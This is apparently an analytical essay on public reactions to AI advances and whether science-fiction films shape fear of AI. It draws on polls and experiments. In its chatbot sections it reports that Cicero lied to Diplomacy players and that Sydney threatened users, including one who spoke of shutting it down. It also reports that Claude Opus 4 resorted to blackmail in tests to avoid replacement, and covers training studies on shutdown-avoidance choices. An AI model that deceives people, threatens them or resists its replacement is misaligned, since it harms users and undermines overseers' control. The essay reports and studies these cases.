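OpenAI's claim to have solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Problem had elements that could have come from a film. The work used ten thousand machines running on a secret model, and the result implies that water could, in theory, spontaneously explode, although mathematicians and physicists do not expect this to happen in the real world. But The New York Times' *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes Millennium Problem in 88 hours* also described the problem as having "no clear practical value", and much of the press treated a quarrel between people as the dramatic part of the story.

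The controversy over OpenAI's work on the problem was about the company's conduct rather than its AI's. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI had tackled the problem after learning of a method that he and a colleague, Levent Alpöge, were using on a related one. OpenAI denied this, Scientific American reported. Conover (2026), *AI may have solved one of math’s biggest puzzles, raising controversy*, mentioned the dispute in its headline, and Smithsonian Magazine led with the question of who deserved the credit. *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (Axios, 2026) argued that the affair mattered because researchers need to know whether they can safely use AI companies' tools on unpublished discoveries.

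Concern about AI was rising in the poll reported in YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), which began ten days after OpenAI's announcement. The rise is hard to attribute to the theorem, because much else had happened that month, including the widely read resignation from Anthropic. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, on another September poll, found Americans optimistic about scientific advances in AI but concerned about jobs. Many people may not have registered the proof. On 21 November, in *Do you think AI will be able to solve math problems* (2026), YouGov was still asking whether AI *will* solve problems that the best human mathematicians cannot, as if it had not already done so.

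### Art theft

The image generators drew the most sustained complaints of the six. Computers had made pictures before, but with DALL-E, Stable Diffusion and Midjourney, anyone could type a few words and get a convincing illustration in seconds. The programs learned to do this from huge collections of images and text that their makers had gathered from the internet, often without asking the artists.

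In 2022 an AI-generated picture won first prize in the digital art competition at the Colorado State Fair, and critics accused the man who entered it of cheating. One artist told NBC News that the programs were committing "forgery" and "art theft". A New York Times story warned that robots were "coming for artists", but the threat was to artists' livelihoods rather than their lives. A group of artists sued companies that make image generators, and so did the picture agency Getty Images. Lawsuits count as action, one of the three measures of concern, and none of the other five advances prompted action on the same scale.

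In *Artists or art thieves?* (2024), Brewer, Cuddy and colleagues tested how messages of this kind affect opinion. They surveyed 1,035 Americans in December 2022. About a fifth saw no message, and each of the others saw one of four real tweets. Everyone then answered questions on scales from 0 to 4. Three questions measured support for AI art, and two measured negative beliefs, that image generators would steal artists' styles and take their jobs. The table shows how far each group differed from the group that saw no tweet.

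| Tweet | Support for AI art | Belief in theft and job loss |
|---|---|---|
| The founder of an AI image company says that making AI art "is real art" | +0.23 | −0.14 (not significant) |
| An artist is "extremely concerned" about images that look entirely human-made | −0.28 | +0.18 (borderline) |
| CNN reports that artists are "furious" that their work was used to train AI | −0.16 (borderline) | +0.01 (not significant) |
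| The New York Times gives both sides of the Colorado dispute | −0.08 (not significant) | +0.01 (not significant) |

Reading one tweet moved support by about a quarter of a point, at least for a few minutes. Beliefs about theft and jobs hardly moved compared with the group that saw nothing. The only clear difference on those beliefs, 0.32 points, was between readers of the founder's tweet and readers of the concerned artist's. In the paper's text the founder's readers are the more negative group, but in its table of results the artist's readers are, which makes more sense.

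Across the sample, 51 per cent agreed that image generators would take artists' jobs and 47 per cent that they would steal artists' styles, while 21 per cent disagreed with each claim. Even so, more people supported developing the programs than opposed it, by 36 to 20 per cent.

Brewer and colleagues also asked how often people watched science fiction. Those who watched it nearly every day scored 0.39 points higher on support for AI art than those who seldom or never did, the opposite of what we would expect if the genre mainly taught viewers to fear machines. They also scored 0.21 points higher on belief that AI art involves theft and job loss. People who closely followed technology news showed the same pattern more strongly. Brewer and colleagues suggest that science fiction depicts helpful machines, such as Data, as well as threatening ones, such as Skynet. Or perhaps people with a strong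 interest in technology watch more science fiction and see more on both sides of the question. The results do not show which explanation is right, and the researchers did not ask which programmes people watched.

One result does suggest that fiction plays a role. The concerned artist's tweet reduced support more among people who watched more science fiction, who may have been more receptive to a warning. But the researchers tested for several such differences, and this was the only significant one linked to science fiction viewing, so it could easily be a fluke.

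Art theft counts as a familiar story only under a broad definition. Brewer and colleagues use "Pandora's box" for any frame in which a new technology unleashes harm on society. They treat "Frankenstein's monster" as another name for this frame and include art theft and lost jobs in it. Image generators fitted that very old story, but they matched none of the five elements on the checklist. No tweet in the experiment mentioned a machine with a will of its own, and Hollywood had not made a well-known film about an image generator.

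The image generators are therefore good evidence that an advance can cause concern without resembling the rogue-machine story. The survey cannot show that concern rose, because it has no earlier figures for comparison. Some respondents may have been thinking of ChatGPT, which had come out about a week before the survey began.

### Other reasons to stay calm

People may have stayed calm about some of these advances for reasons unrelated to films. Perhaps they could not use the system, saw obvious benefits in it, had not seen it hurt anyone, or could not tell why it mattered. The next table compares five of the six cases on these points. The entries are judgments, not measurements.

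| System | Could the public use it? | Was the benefit plain? | Was anyone visibly hurt? | Was it easy to grasp? | Main reaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Blue | No | No | Only in pride | Yes | Talk of human defeat |
| AlphaGo | No | No | Only in pride | Yes | Some fear, mainly in South Korea |
| AlphaFold | Mainly scientists | Yes | No | No | Approval from those who knew of it |
| Image generators | Yes | Disputed | Yes, artists | Yes | Complaints of theft and lost work |
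| Navier–Stokes solution | No | No | No, though two mathematicians disputed the credit | No | Admiration and a quarrel over credit |

Lack of access does very little to explain why these systems rarely raised fears of rogue machines. Stable Diffusion had more than 10 million daily users by September 2022, and the complaints were still about copying and pay. Hardly anyone could play against Deep Blue or AlphaGo, yet they provoked far more talk of human defeat than the programs people had on their own laptops.

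AlphaFold probably raised little fear partly because its benefits were obvious, and the same seems true of surgical robots. Obvious benefits cannot explain why the Navier–Stokes proof also caused little alarm, because its practical value was unclear even to the journalists who praised it.

Visible harm explains these reactions better. People complained about image generators because of what the programs did to artists, and they complained much less about systems that had injured nobody. We would expect this if concern comes from harm, dread and distrust. The headlines of 1997 and the dread in South Korea are harder to explain this way, since Kasparov and Lee each lost only a match. Explaining them would require counting the loss of human superiority as a harm, and then almost any leap in AI ability would count as one.

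How easy an advance is to understand seems to best explain whether it drew a strong reaction from the general public. Anyone can understand a chess result or a picture that looks hand-painted. A protein structure or a singularity in a differential equation takes several paragraphs to explain, and most readers will stop before the end. But this explains only how strongly people react, not why chess led to talk of mankind's defeat and pictures led to lawsuits.

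The tone of the news may also have mattered. Brewer and colleagues concluded that coverage of AI was more often hopeful than gloomy, based on content analyses such as *Framing Artificial Intelligence in American Newspapers* (Chuan, Tsai and Cho, 2019), which covered five newspapers from 2009 to 2018. Readers who read about AlphaFold in a hopeful article had little reason to think of Skynet.

The theory that alarm depends on familiar stories correctly predicts that image generators and a mathematical proof would not make people fear a machine revolt. But this is weak evidence for the theory, because people rarely expect a machine to rebel when nothing about it suggests rebellion, whether or not they have seen the films. AlphaGo and the image generators also count somewhat against it. AlphaGo caused some fear of machines although it barely resembled the stories, and the image generators, which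 did not resemble them at all, caused plenty of concern of another kind.

### Cicero's lies

Cicero is awkward for the opposite reason, because it did something that HAL does and few people minded. It plays Diplomacy, a board game for seven players set in Europe before the First World War. The game has no dice. Players negotiate in private, write down their moves in secret and then reveal them together, so winning depends on persuading people and knowing when to break agreements with them. Cicero used a language model to write its messages and a planning program to predict the other players' moves and choose its own. In 40 online games against people in 2022, it ranked in the top tenth of those who had played more than once.

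Meta's researchers had tried to make Cicero largely honest. Peter Park and colleagues, who later collected examples of AI deception, describe a game in which Cicero, playing France, agreed with Germany to trick England. It promised to defend England if anyone invaded the North Sea, then told Germany that it was ready to attack. Cicero sounds a good deal like HAL here, because it lied in friendly language to people who trusted it.

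The setting probably made the difference. Diplomacy players expect to be lied to, and the most they could lose was a game. Cicero's lies also served the goal Meta had given it, which was to win. If the same program had deceived customers while selling them insurance, the harm would have been real and the reaction might have been quite different, even though the program would have resembled HAL no more closely.

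The case of Cicero doesn't help us decide which explanation is right, because nearly all of them predict that it would cause little alarm. It showed one or two elements of the story, it hurt nobody, and few people outside a small community of players and researchers had heard of it. It also had little time to become better known. Meta announced it on 22 November 2022, and eight days later OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot that anyone could try.

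## Why chatbots bring the films to mind

ChatGPT let anyone with an internet connection talk to a machine, which nobody could do with Deep Blue or AlphaFold. Conversation alone can supply three of the five elements of the rogue-machine story. A chatbot usually has a name and calls itself "I", so people can treat it as one machine even if it runs on thousands of computers. It may write that it wants or fears something, which looks like a will of its own. It can also refuse a request or lie. The other two elements, power over human lives and loss of control, require more than conversation, although a chatbot can write about both.

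HAL is the film machine most like a chatbot, because audiences know it almost entirely through its voice and its most famous line is a polite refusal. Deceit alone does not seem enough to alarm people, since few minded when Meta's Cicero lied in Diplomacy, a game where everyone expects lies.

### LaMDA and the fear of being turned off

Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer, became convinced that the chatbot LaMDA was sentient and published a transcript, *Is LaMDA Sentient?* (2022), to persuade others. Near the start, he told LaMDA he assumed it wanted more people at Google to know it was sentient, and asked if that was true. LaMDA agreed and added, "I am, in fact, a person." When he later asked what it was afraid of, it said it deeply feared being switched off and compared this to dying.

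The transcript reads as a single conversation, but Lemoine and a colleague assembled it from nine, held on two days in March 2022. They shortened the text, reworded some of their own questions and changed the order of some exchanges, but left LaMDA's replies unchanged. They explained in a closing note that the program's personality could vary from one conversation to the next. Readers therefore got a more consistent impression of its personality than the two engineers had.

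Journalists thought of HAL at once. The Irish Times' *Google engineer put on leave after saying AI chatbot has become sentient* (2022), a reprinted Guardian report, called the chatbot's exchange about being turned off "eerily reminiscent" of *2001*. The Economist's *Could artificial intelligence become sentient?* carried a still of HAL, and Futurism's *I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* took its headline from HAL's refusal. DW's *Google's 'sentient' AI* (2022) added *Westworld*, *Blade Runner* and *Short Circuit*.

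Yet LaMDA had not refused to do anything. In the transcript, it is eager to please and keeps offering to help. It shows only two of the five elements, a name and an apparent will, and the comparison with HAL rests largely on one answer about being switched off. Script theory would predict that one answer could be enough, because a single phrase can bring a whole plot to mind.

The words that reminded reporters of a murderous computer made Lemoine himself feel protective rather than frightened. He tried to hire a lawyer for LaMDA, and before his suspension he wrote to 200 colleagues that it was "a sweet kid" and asked them to take good care of it. He explained his belief in religious terms, telling NPR, in a report carried by Michigan Public (2022), that he had been asking the program about religion when "one day it told me it had a soul". The only film robot in the transcript is Johnny 5,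 the friendly hero of *Short Circuit* (1986). Lemoine's colleague brought up the character, though DW wrongly credited Lemoine.

### Sydney and the blackmail tests

In February 2023 Microsoft added a chatbot, built on OpenAI's technology, to its search engine Bing. The New York Times columnist Kevin Roose talked to it for two hours and described the experience in *A Conversation With Bing's Chatbot Left Me Deeply Unsettled* (2023). He told the chatbot about the psychologist Carl Jung's idea of a "shadow self", the part of a person that holds hidden desires, and urged it to describe its own as freely as it could. It first warned him that this was only an experiment. Then it wrote that it was tired of its rules and the Bing team, and added, "I want to be free" and "I want to be alive." Later it said its name was Sydney and it loved him, and insisted that he did not love his wife. Roose tried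 to change the subject, but it kept coming back to love, and he had trouble sleeping that night.

Other users had hostile exchanges with the chatbot. When an Associated Press reporter asked it to explain itself, it compared him to Hitler and claimed to have evidence linking him to a murder in the 1990s (quoted in BigDATAwire, 2023). Fox Business' *Microsoft AI chatbot threatens to expose personal info* brought up HAL in its report that the chatbot had threatened to ruin the reputation of a user who had talked of shutting it down. *Bing Unbound*, a newsletter's roundup of such incidents, wrote that the chatbot "spoke like a classic Hollywood rogue AI". A commentator for OnlySky found it hard not to think of HAL.

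Sydney scores three on the checklist if ignoring a user and writing about breaking Microsoft's rules count as disobedience. But Roose told his readers that Sydney could not carry out any of its dark wishes, and Microsoft could shorten its conversations at any time.

Sydney's manner alone did not cause a public outcry. According to Fortune (2023), months before Roose's column an earlier version told a user in India that he was "alone and powerless" and that nobody would believe him if he reported it. That exchange seems to have attracted wide notice only after the column appeared. The much-publicised launch and Roose's large readership probably mattered as much as the resemblance to HAL.

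The third case was a threat made in a test. In May 2025 Anthropic reported that its model Claude Opus 4 often resorted to blackmail when placed in an invented workplace where people planned to replace it. Nolan (2025) reported in *Anthropic's new AI model threatened to reveal engineer's affair* that the model threatened to reveal private information about the engineer it believed was responsible for the plan. Quartz opened its story with HAL's speech to Bowman about the plan to disconnect HAL, and wrote that the lines might as well have come from Anthropic's tests.

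This model resembled the films more closely than LaMDA did, because it acted to prevent its replacement rather than only writing that it feared one. It had a name, an apparent wish to survive, and a readiness to act against the people in charge of it, so it also scores three. Nobody was in danger, since the engineer and his affair were fictional.

### Remembering a story or meeting a mind

Reporters mentioned HAL in all three cases, but that doesn't show whether HAL was why anyone felt uneasy. A talking machine may remind people of the film, which then makes them afraid. Or they may respond to the machine as they would to a person, and think of the film afterwards, when they look for a way to describe what happened.

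The second account has a long history in psychology. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) describes research from the 1990s suggesting that people apply etiquette, stereotypes and other social habits to computers without consciously believing that they are human. These habits are scripts too, but people learn them from dealing with one another rather than from films. For example, someone who reads "You are alone and powerless" already knows from experience with other people what kind of person would write that.

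A person can have this reaction even if the machine has no mind. DW quotes the scientist Gary Marcus, who compared belief in LaMDA's sentience to seeing Mother Teresa in a cinnamon bun.

The two accounts make different predictions about people who have never met the rogue-machine story. If remembered stories do the work, such people should find Sydney faulty or rude but no more alarming than any other broken program. If people respond directly to an apparent mind, they should be as disturbed by Sydney as film-goers are. With C for a rise in concern, T for humanlike talk and K for knowing the films:

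- story recall: P(C | T, no K) = P(C | no T, no K)
- direct perception: P(C | T, no K) > P(C | no T, no K)

The strict form of direct perception also implies that knowing the films adds nothing, so P(C | T, K) = P(C | T, no K). Both processes could operate in the same person. Talk would then disturb everyone somewhat, and people who know the films more.

Nobody seems to have run this test on people unfamiliar with the films, so the evidence is indirect. Roose's column supports direct perception. He compared Sydney to a moody teenager, then to a flirt and a stalker, and its search mode to a reference librarian. He mentioned films only in an aside, remarking that an engineer in a movie would now run to pull the plug. Sydney frightened him even though he knew how such programs work, had rolled his eyes at Lemoine the year before, and wrote that Sydney was not sentient. But he had certainly heard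 of HAL, and a column written after the event is a poor record of what came to mind first.

An older example suggests the same thing. In the 1960s, before *2001* reached cinemas, the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum found that people confided in ELIZA, a simple program that mostly turned their statements into questions. They can't have been thinking of HAL, but they may have known other fictional robots, and they felt something closer to trust than to alarm.

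Story recall better explains the reaction to LaMDA. If readers had responded only to what the program wrote, we would expect most to have felt sorry for it, as Lemoine did, because it wrote about loneliness and wanting friends. A headline based on HAL's refusal adds a threat that isn't in the transcript.

### An experiment with humanlike language

The way people describe chatbots, as well as what chatbots say, may bring the films to mind. Critics have long complained that journalists and companies mislead people by writing that a model "thinks" or "decides". If such verbs are enough to suggest a mind or remind readers of HAL, changing them should change what readers believe.

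Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, tested this on 815 Americans with no background in computer science. Each person answered questions about AI before and after reading a briefing packet of seven or eight pages. Four of the five packets were neutral explainers drawn from published articles. The researchers wrote two about large language models, the systems behind chatbots, and two about recommendation systems, which suggest films or products. One packet in each pair was full of anthropomorphism and the other had none. The anthropomorphic packet on language models said that nobody understands how they "think and make the decisions they do", while the other said that nobody understands "the mechanisms behind them". The fifth packet, read by 97 participants, consisted of unedited warnings about AI.

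The questions covered who is to blame when AI causes harm, whether people could lose control of it, whether it will replace doctors and teachers, whether safety testing works, and whether AI is good for society. Hou and colleagues derived 13 measures from the answers. They calculated the effect of the wording as the average change among people who read the humanlike version minus the average change among those who read the plain one:

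effect = (after − before, humanlike) − (after − before, plain)

They then used Bayes factors to compare how well the data fit two claims, that the wording had an effect and that it had none. Unlike an ordinary significance test, a Bayes factor can provide evidence that an effect is absent or very small.

With both technologies combined, the evidence favoured no effect on 12 of the 13 measures and was inconclusive on the last, about whether AI will match human teachers. For language models alone, the evidence favoured no effect on seven measures, was inconclusive on five, and weakly favoured an effect on the question about teachers.

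The measure closest to the films was agreement, on a five-point scale, with statements about loss of control. Agreement fell in every group, probably because the statements people saw after reading were more extreme than those they saw before. Among readers of the language-model packets, it fell by 0.29 points with humanlike wording and 0.41 with plain wording. Among readers of the recommendation-system packets, it fell by 0.06 points more with humanlike wording than with plain wording. The combined result favoured no effect, but the result for language models alone was inconclusive, so describing chatbots as if they were people could still have a small effect.

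After reading the warnings, people had a worse view of AI's effect on society, with a Bayes factor of about 147,000 in favour of a real change. They also became less confident in safety testing, although the researchers asked different questions about testing before and after, which may explain part of the drop. One of the three articles in this packet was Anthropic's account of the blackmail tests, and the others warned of catastrophes, false information and other dangers. The experiment cannot show whether readers were persuaded by the account of a machine that behaved like HAL or by the other warnings.

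After reading the warnings, people also used more humanlike language when describing a picture of someone chatting with an AI. Hou and colleagues call the evidence for this strong, but they report a Bayes factor of 2.7, which is usually considered weak.

These results make it unlikely that a few humanlike verbs in an article frighten readers. They are much weaker evidence about chatbots, because the participants read about machines and did not talk to one. "The model thinks" is also milder than "I want to be alive." Eighty-nine per cent of the participants had used a chatbot before, so most already had an impression of these programs that an article may not easily change. Months of reading such articles could still have an effect that one session did not.

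### Belief in AI minds

American adults' views on whether any existing AI is sentient did not change significantly between 2021 and 2023, as chatbots spread. Anthis and colleagues surveyed them in late 2021, before the dispute over LaMDA, and again in April and May 2023, after ChatGPT and Sydney. In 2023, 18.8 per cent said that some existing AI was sentient, 42.2 per cent said that none was, and 39.0 per cent were not sure. If conversation makes people see minds in machines, belief in such minds should have grown over this period.

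The researchers also asked people to rate, from 0 to 100, how far AI has particular mental abilities. In a separate survey in mid-2023, they asked the same about large language models.

| Ability | AI in general, 2021 | AI in general, 2023 | Large language models, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking analytically | 62.7 | 67.1 | 57.7 |
| Being rational | 51.4 | 53.8 | 48.0 |
| Experiencing emotions | 34.3 | 36.8 | 32.7 |
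| Having feelings | 33.7 | 36.5 | 31.9 |

Ratings for AI in general rose by two to four points. But people credited language models, the kind of AI that talks, with less of a mind than AI in general. The survey's definitions may explain some of this gap. Anthis and colleagues described language models as algorithms trained on massive datasets, while their definition of AI in general included robots and virtual copies of human brains, which sound more like something from a film.

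Concern about AI rose faster than the belief that it has a mind. The share of people who thought AI might harm them personally rose from 50.7 to 58.7 per cent, and the share who thought it might harm future generations rose from 69.2 to 74.7 per cent. So a growing belief that machines are sentient probably did not cause much of the increase. Direct perception could still have played a part, because people can respond to a chatbot as if it were a person without believing that it is one, as Roose did.

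In a May 2024 survey of 825 American adults, 59 per cent agreed that AI able to feel or perceive things would be more dangerous to humanity than AI without such experiences, and 14 per cent disagreed (Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, 2025, *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*). Among AI researchers, 46 per cent agreed. The typical adult put the chance that any AI could already have such experiences at 5 per cent, rising to 30 per cent by 2034. Films may have taught people to expect danger from sentient machines, since those in films so often turn violent, but people also know from ordinary life that someone with feelings can bear a grudge.

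### Chatbots that learned from the stories

Chatbots may resemble film machines partly because they copy stories about them. A language model learns by predicting the next words in an enormous collection of text, which includes novels, film summaries and decades of argument about whether AI will rebel. When Lemoine asked LaMDA what it feared, a science-fiction answer was among the most likely replies. The Economist made this point in 2022, and Roose wondered whether Sydney had drawn on novels in which an AI seduces a human.

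Anthropic reached a similar conclusion about the blackmail in *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026). The paper argues that the model took the test as the opening of a dramatic story and continued it as an AI in such a story would, drawing on expectations "most likely" learned from science fiction. In a related test, the model behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, as if it were no longer playing the character that Anthropic had trained. Further training on both documents about Anthropic's principles for Claude and new stories about well-behaved AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent.

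New stories can improve a model's behaviour, but this does not prove that old ones caused the problem. Kutasov and colleagues also blame a gap in Anthropic's own safety training, which had consisted mostly of ordinary chats and had not prepared the model to act by itself. Public accounts mostly left this out. Anthropic's statement on social media, quoted in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Traces Claude's 'Blackmail' Behavior to Online AI Narratives*, named "internet text that portrays AI as evil" as the original source of the behaviour. Leistner's report for Euronews simplified the explanation further in its headline: *Anthropic says 'evil AI' stories were responsible for Claude's blackmail attempts* (2026).

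Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) ran a more direct test in *Alignment Pretraining*. They trained four versions of a small language model from scratch. One learned from ordinary internet text, and another from text with most material about AI removed, including passages about villains such as HAL. The other two learned from ordinary text plus invented documents, which made up about 1 per cent of the total. One model's documents showed AIs behaving badly, and the other's showed them behaving well. Each model then chose between two actions in thousands of short scenarios, where the bad action might let an AI avoid shutdown or gain power. The scenarios came in two sets, and the invented documents covered the situations in only the first.

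| What the model learned from | Bad choices, first set | Bad choices, second set |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Text with most mentions of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text plus badly behaved AIs | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary text plus well-behaved AIs | 9% | 6% |

The text about AI in a model's training data evidently affects its answers. But the filter removed news and research about AI as well as fiction, so the experiment cannot show how much of the difference is due to films and novels. Adding more bad examples had only a small effect, and none on the second set of questions. The experiment also tested which options a model chose in a quiz, which is very different from testing whether it would blackmail someone.

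If the copying explanation is even partly right, the test with people who know no such films becomes harder to interpret. Someone who had never heard of HAL could open a chatbot, read that it dreads being switched off, and become alarmed. The person would be responding directly to what the chatbot wrote, but it might have written that only because the model had learned it from fiction. Stories would then have contributed to the alarm even though the person didn't remember any.

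A threat copied from fiction can still do harm. An engineer who receives a blackmail message has the same problem whether the program took the idea from a thriller or came up with it some other way.

### Lawn rakes and shopping lists

Most conversations with chatbots are nothing like Roose's. Towards the end of his two hours, he asked Sydney to help him buy a rake, and it gave him advice and a list of links before declaring its love again. He thought most people would use the program for homework and shopping, and Microsoft told him that the vast majority of conversations were shorter and more focused than his.

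Routine use gives people a new script for talking machines, in which they ask for something, get an answer, notice a mistake and ask again. Anthis and colleagues describe such routines among people who use voice assistants like Alexa. Once people know this script, they no longer need HAL to make sense of a chatbot that says "I". This seems to be roughly what happened to the students in Budapest, who relied less on films once they had used ChatGPT.

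Chatbots' eerie lines also become less impressive as people gain experience with them. ZDNet's *Sentient?*, a review of Lemoine's transcript, finds LaMDA "barely lifelike" and much like any other chatbot to someone who has seen what they write. Companies have also removed some of the behavior that recalls the films. According to Anthropic, later versions of Claude stopped resorting to blackmail after changes in training.

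Familiarity could also have the opposite effect. People remember events that break a routine, so a threat from a chatbot that has written their shopping lists for a year might shock them more than one from a chatbot they had never used. Journalists also favour such events and rarely report on ordinary, helpful answers. People who know chatbots mainly from the news therefore get a far more HAL-like impression of them than people who use one every day. If the comparison with HAL is an important source of alarm, alarm should be strongest among people who read about chatbots but seldom use them.

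## Whether films and their images change opinion about AI

Studies, mostly in the United States, have usually found little sign that films or their images make people more afraid of AI. Researchers have tested whether people who have watched many films about AI worry more than those who have watched few, and whether a picture of the Terminator makes an audience more worried. How much the results prove depends on the method.

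Surveys that ask people what they watch and what they think of AI can show that viewing and attitudes are correlated, but the attitudes may have come first. Someone who already distrusts machines may enjoy *The Terminator* for that reason, or avoid it. Surveying the same people again months later helps, because it shows whether heavy viewers' opinions changed differently from other people's.

In some experiments, researchers use a picture or a phrase to remind randomly chosen people of a film just before asking for their opinion. Because the choice is random, a clear difference between those who were reminded and those who weren't is probably due to the reminder. But the reminder only calls up a story people already know, so these experiments can't show what people would think if they had never heard it.

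Showing people a whole film they have not seen is the best test of how much a film can change opinion. Such experiments are slow and expensive. The one described below had 56 participants, and any audience will have seen other films.

Nearly all this research measures agreement and has little to say about priority or action.

### Viewers and non-viewers

In the most useful survey, *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence*, Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues (2022) questioned 1,936 American adults in March 2020 and 1,205 of them again about six months later. They asked how often each person watched science fiction, followed technology news and talked about new technology. They also asked for views on developing AI, funding research on it and banning it, and averaged the answers into a score from 0 (strong opposition) to 4 (strong support).

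Watching science fiction did not by itself predict how much people supported AI in March, or whether their support had risen or fallen by the autumn.

The researchers also asked people what first came to mind when they thought of AI. Eleven per cent mentioned science fiction, but only 35 people named *The Terminator* or Skynet, and ten named HAL or *2001*. Those who mentioned science fiction were no more opposed to AI than others of similar politics, education and habits. Another 13 per cent thought first of a danger, such as lost jobs, surveillance or machines taking over, and their support for AI was about a quarter of a point lower. People who followed technology news were especially likely to think of a danger first, but frequent viewers of science fiction were not.

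Viewing mattered only in combination with other habits. The table shows how much support for AI the researchers' statistical model predicts for the autumn. "Seldom" means less than a few times a month, and "often" means nearly every day.

| Other habit | Seldom watches science fiction | Often watches science fiction |
|---|---|---|
| Seldom follows technology news | 2.33 | 2.40 |
| Often follows technology news | 2.30 | 2.89 |
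| Seldom talks about technology | 2.59 | 2.65 |
| Often talks about technology | 2.48 | 1.77 |

Brewer and colleagues suggest that hopeful news coverage made the friendly machines of fiction more believable to fans, while people tended to talk more about the frightening ones because they make better stories. This is possible, but nobody recorded the conversations. The figures are for people at the extremes of each habit, and all the combinations together explained less than 1 per cent more of the variation in opinion. More than a third of the original sample had dropped out by the autumn.

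A second American study found a closer link between fiction and opinion. For *Public understanding of artificial intelligence through entertainment media* (2022), Nader, Toprac and colleagues ran focus groups and an online survey with 1,222 responses. People's beliefs about AI in entertainment were significantly related to their beliefs about AI in reality. Films may have shaped their beliefs about real AI, but those beliefs could also have affected how they saw the films, since someone who expects real machines to become dangerous will probably find dangerous film machines more realistic.

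*Cross-cultural narratives of weaponised artificial intelligence* (Bode, Huelss and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey that asked people whether popular culture had influenced them. YouGov questioned just over 500 adults in each of France, India, Japan and the United States in December 2022 and January 2023. Fifty-seven per cent of Indian respondents and 51 per cent of American respondents said that portrayals of AI weapons had influenced their thinking about regulation. Thirty-nine per cent of French respondents said the same, although the paper's conclusion counts France among the countries where most respondents reported this influence. Fifty-one per cent of Japanese respondents were unsure.

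People may remember a film well without knowing whether it changed their minds. When the researchers asked how popular culture had influenced them, 42 per cent of American and 76 per cent of Japanese respondents said they did not know. Most of those who gave reasons for wanting regulation did not mention popular culture.

The differences between the countries are more informative than these self-reports. Indians and Americans knew the stories about AI weapons best, and only 9 per cent of Indians said that none of the stories had influenced them, compared with 34 per cent of Japanese respondents. The story of a machine uprising had little influence in Japan. Yet Japanese respondents were overwhelmingly negative about AI weapons, and Indians were the most favourable of the four countries' respondents. A 2020 Ipsos poll that Bode and colleagues cite found the same contrast: 59 per cent of Japanese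 people opposed autonomous weapons, and 56 per cent of Indians supported them.

If fear of AI weapons depended on the stories, we would expect the opposite. But four countries are too few to establish a pattern, and they differ in other ways that matter more to opinions about weapons. Several Japanese respondents objected to all war, and some mentioned their country's pacifist constitution. Several Indian respondents welcomed anything that would protect their soldiers.

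### Pictures of Skynet and Siri

The American survey of March 2020 also included an experiment with pictures, reported separately in *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* (Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues, 2021). Everyone read a short definition of AI. Some then read that AI could improve lives and solve many of the world's problems. Others read that it would disrupt lives and "could spell the end of humanity", which the researchers call a "Pandora's box" frame. A third group read both sentences, and a fourth read neither.

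People also saw one of three sets of pictures, or none. One set showed an Amazon smart speaker and the logo of Siri, Apple's voice assistant. Another showed two real household robots. The third, menacing set showed Skynet's logo, a Terminator, and Ultron, the robot villain of a 2015 *Avengers* film. The researchers assigned each person's sentence and pictures independently and at random, which made 16 groups.

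| Sentence | Average support for AI (0 to 4) |
|---|---|
| Neither | 2.50 |
| Hopeful | 2.59 |
| Warning | 2.41 |
| Both | 2.55 |

People who read the warning about the end of humanity were less supportive of AI than those who read the hopeful sentence promising progress, and this was the only statistically significant difference. Support was also slightly lower among people who read the warning than among those who read neither sentence, but that gap could be due to chance, so the experiment does not show that the warning lowers support for AI.

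The pictures had no significant effect by themselves and seemed to matter only when they matched the words. Support was lowest, at 2.22, among people who saw Skynet and Ultron with the warning, and highest, at 2.70, among those who saw the speaker and Siri with the hopeful sentence. Bingaman and colleagues think that people may not have known what to conclude from a picture without the words, which would be an example of resonance.

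The gap of about half a point overstates the effect of the pictures, because it compares the highest and lowest of 16 groups and the sentences account for part of it. The definition of AI may also have weakened the test. Everyone read that people sometimes describe AI as "computers being able to think for themselves", so even those who saw no film picture had read something suggesting a machine with a mind of its own.

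A picture can influence readers only if newspapers print it. *More than humanoid robots and cyborgs?*, by Leidecker-Sandmann, Lüders and colleagues, examined 818 pictures from articles about AI in six national German newspapers and magazines, published in 2019 and in the year after ChatGPT's release. People were the most common subject in both periods, at about 45 per cent of all the things pictured. Robots fell from 16 to 7 per cent, while computers rose from 9 to 13 per cent. Emilia Javorsky of the Future of Life Institute, by contrast, remembers a Terminator in every early article about the institute's work.

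Readers may still have seen more robots than before, because the papers printed over four times as many pictures of AI in the later period. Calculated from the percentages, there were about 35 robots in 2019 and 67 in the later year, nearly all of the later ones humanlike. The study also left out tabloids, and the pattern may be different elsewhere. Leidecker-Sandmann and colleagues cite an automated analysis of news from 2015 to 2019 that found robots were the most common type of picture and became more common over time.

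### "Killer robots"

Campaigners against autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a person deciding, call them "killer robots". Critics accuse the campaigners of using science fiction to frighten people. In 2013 the political scientist Charli Carpenter tested this accusation on 1,000 Americans and reported the results on Duck of Minerva, a blog about world politics.

In one question, half the people read a dry military description of machines choosing targets, and the other half read about "lethal robots". In another, half read about a campaign to ban "fully autonomous weapons" and half about the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. The wording made almost no difference. Most people opposed the weapons, nearly 40 per cent of them strongly, and a majority supported a ban whichever name they read.

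With 500 people reading each version, a gap of less than about six percentage points could easily be due to chance, so the label might have a small effect that the survey missed. A reader of the blog suggested that the name might do the opposite of what critics feared and make a serious subject look like a comic book. Carpenter replied that she had wanted to test both possibilities and had found neither. The name may also have frightened some people and amused about as many others, leaving the average unchanged.

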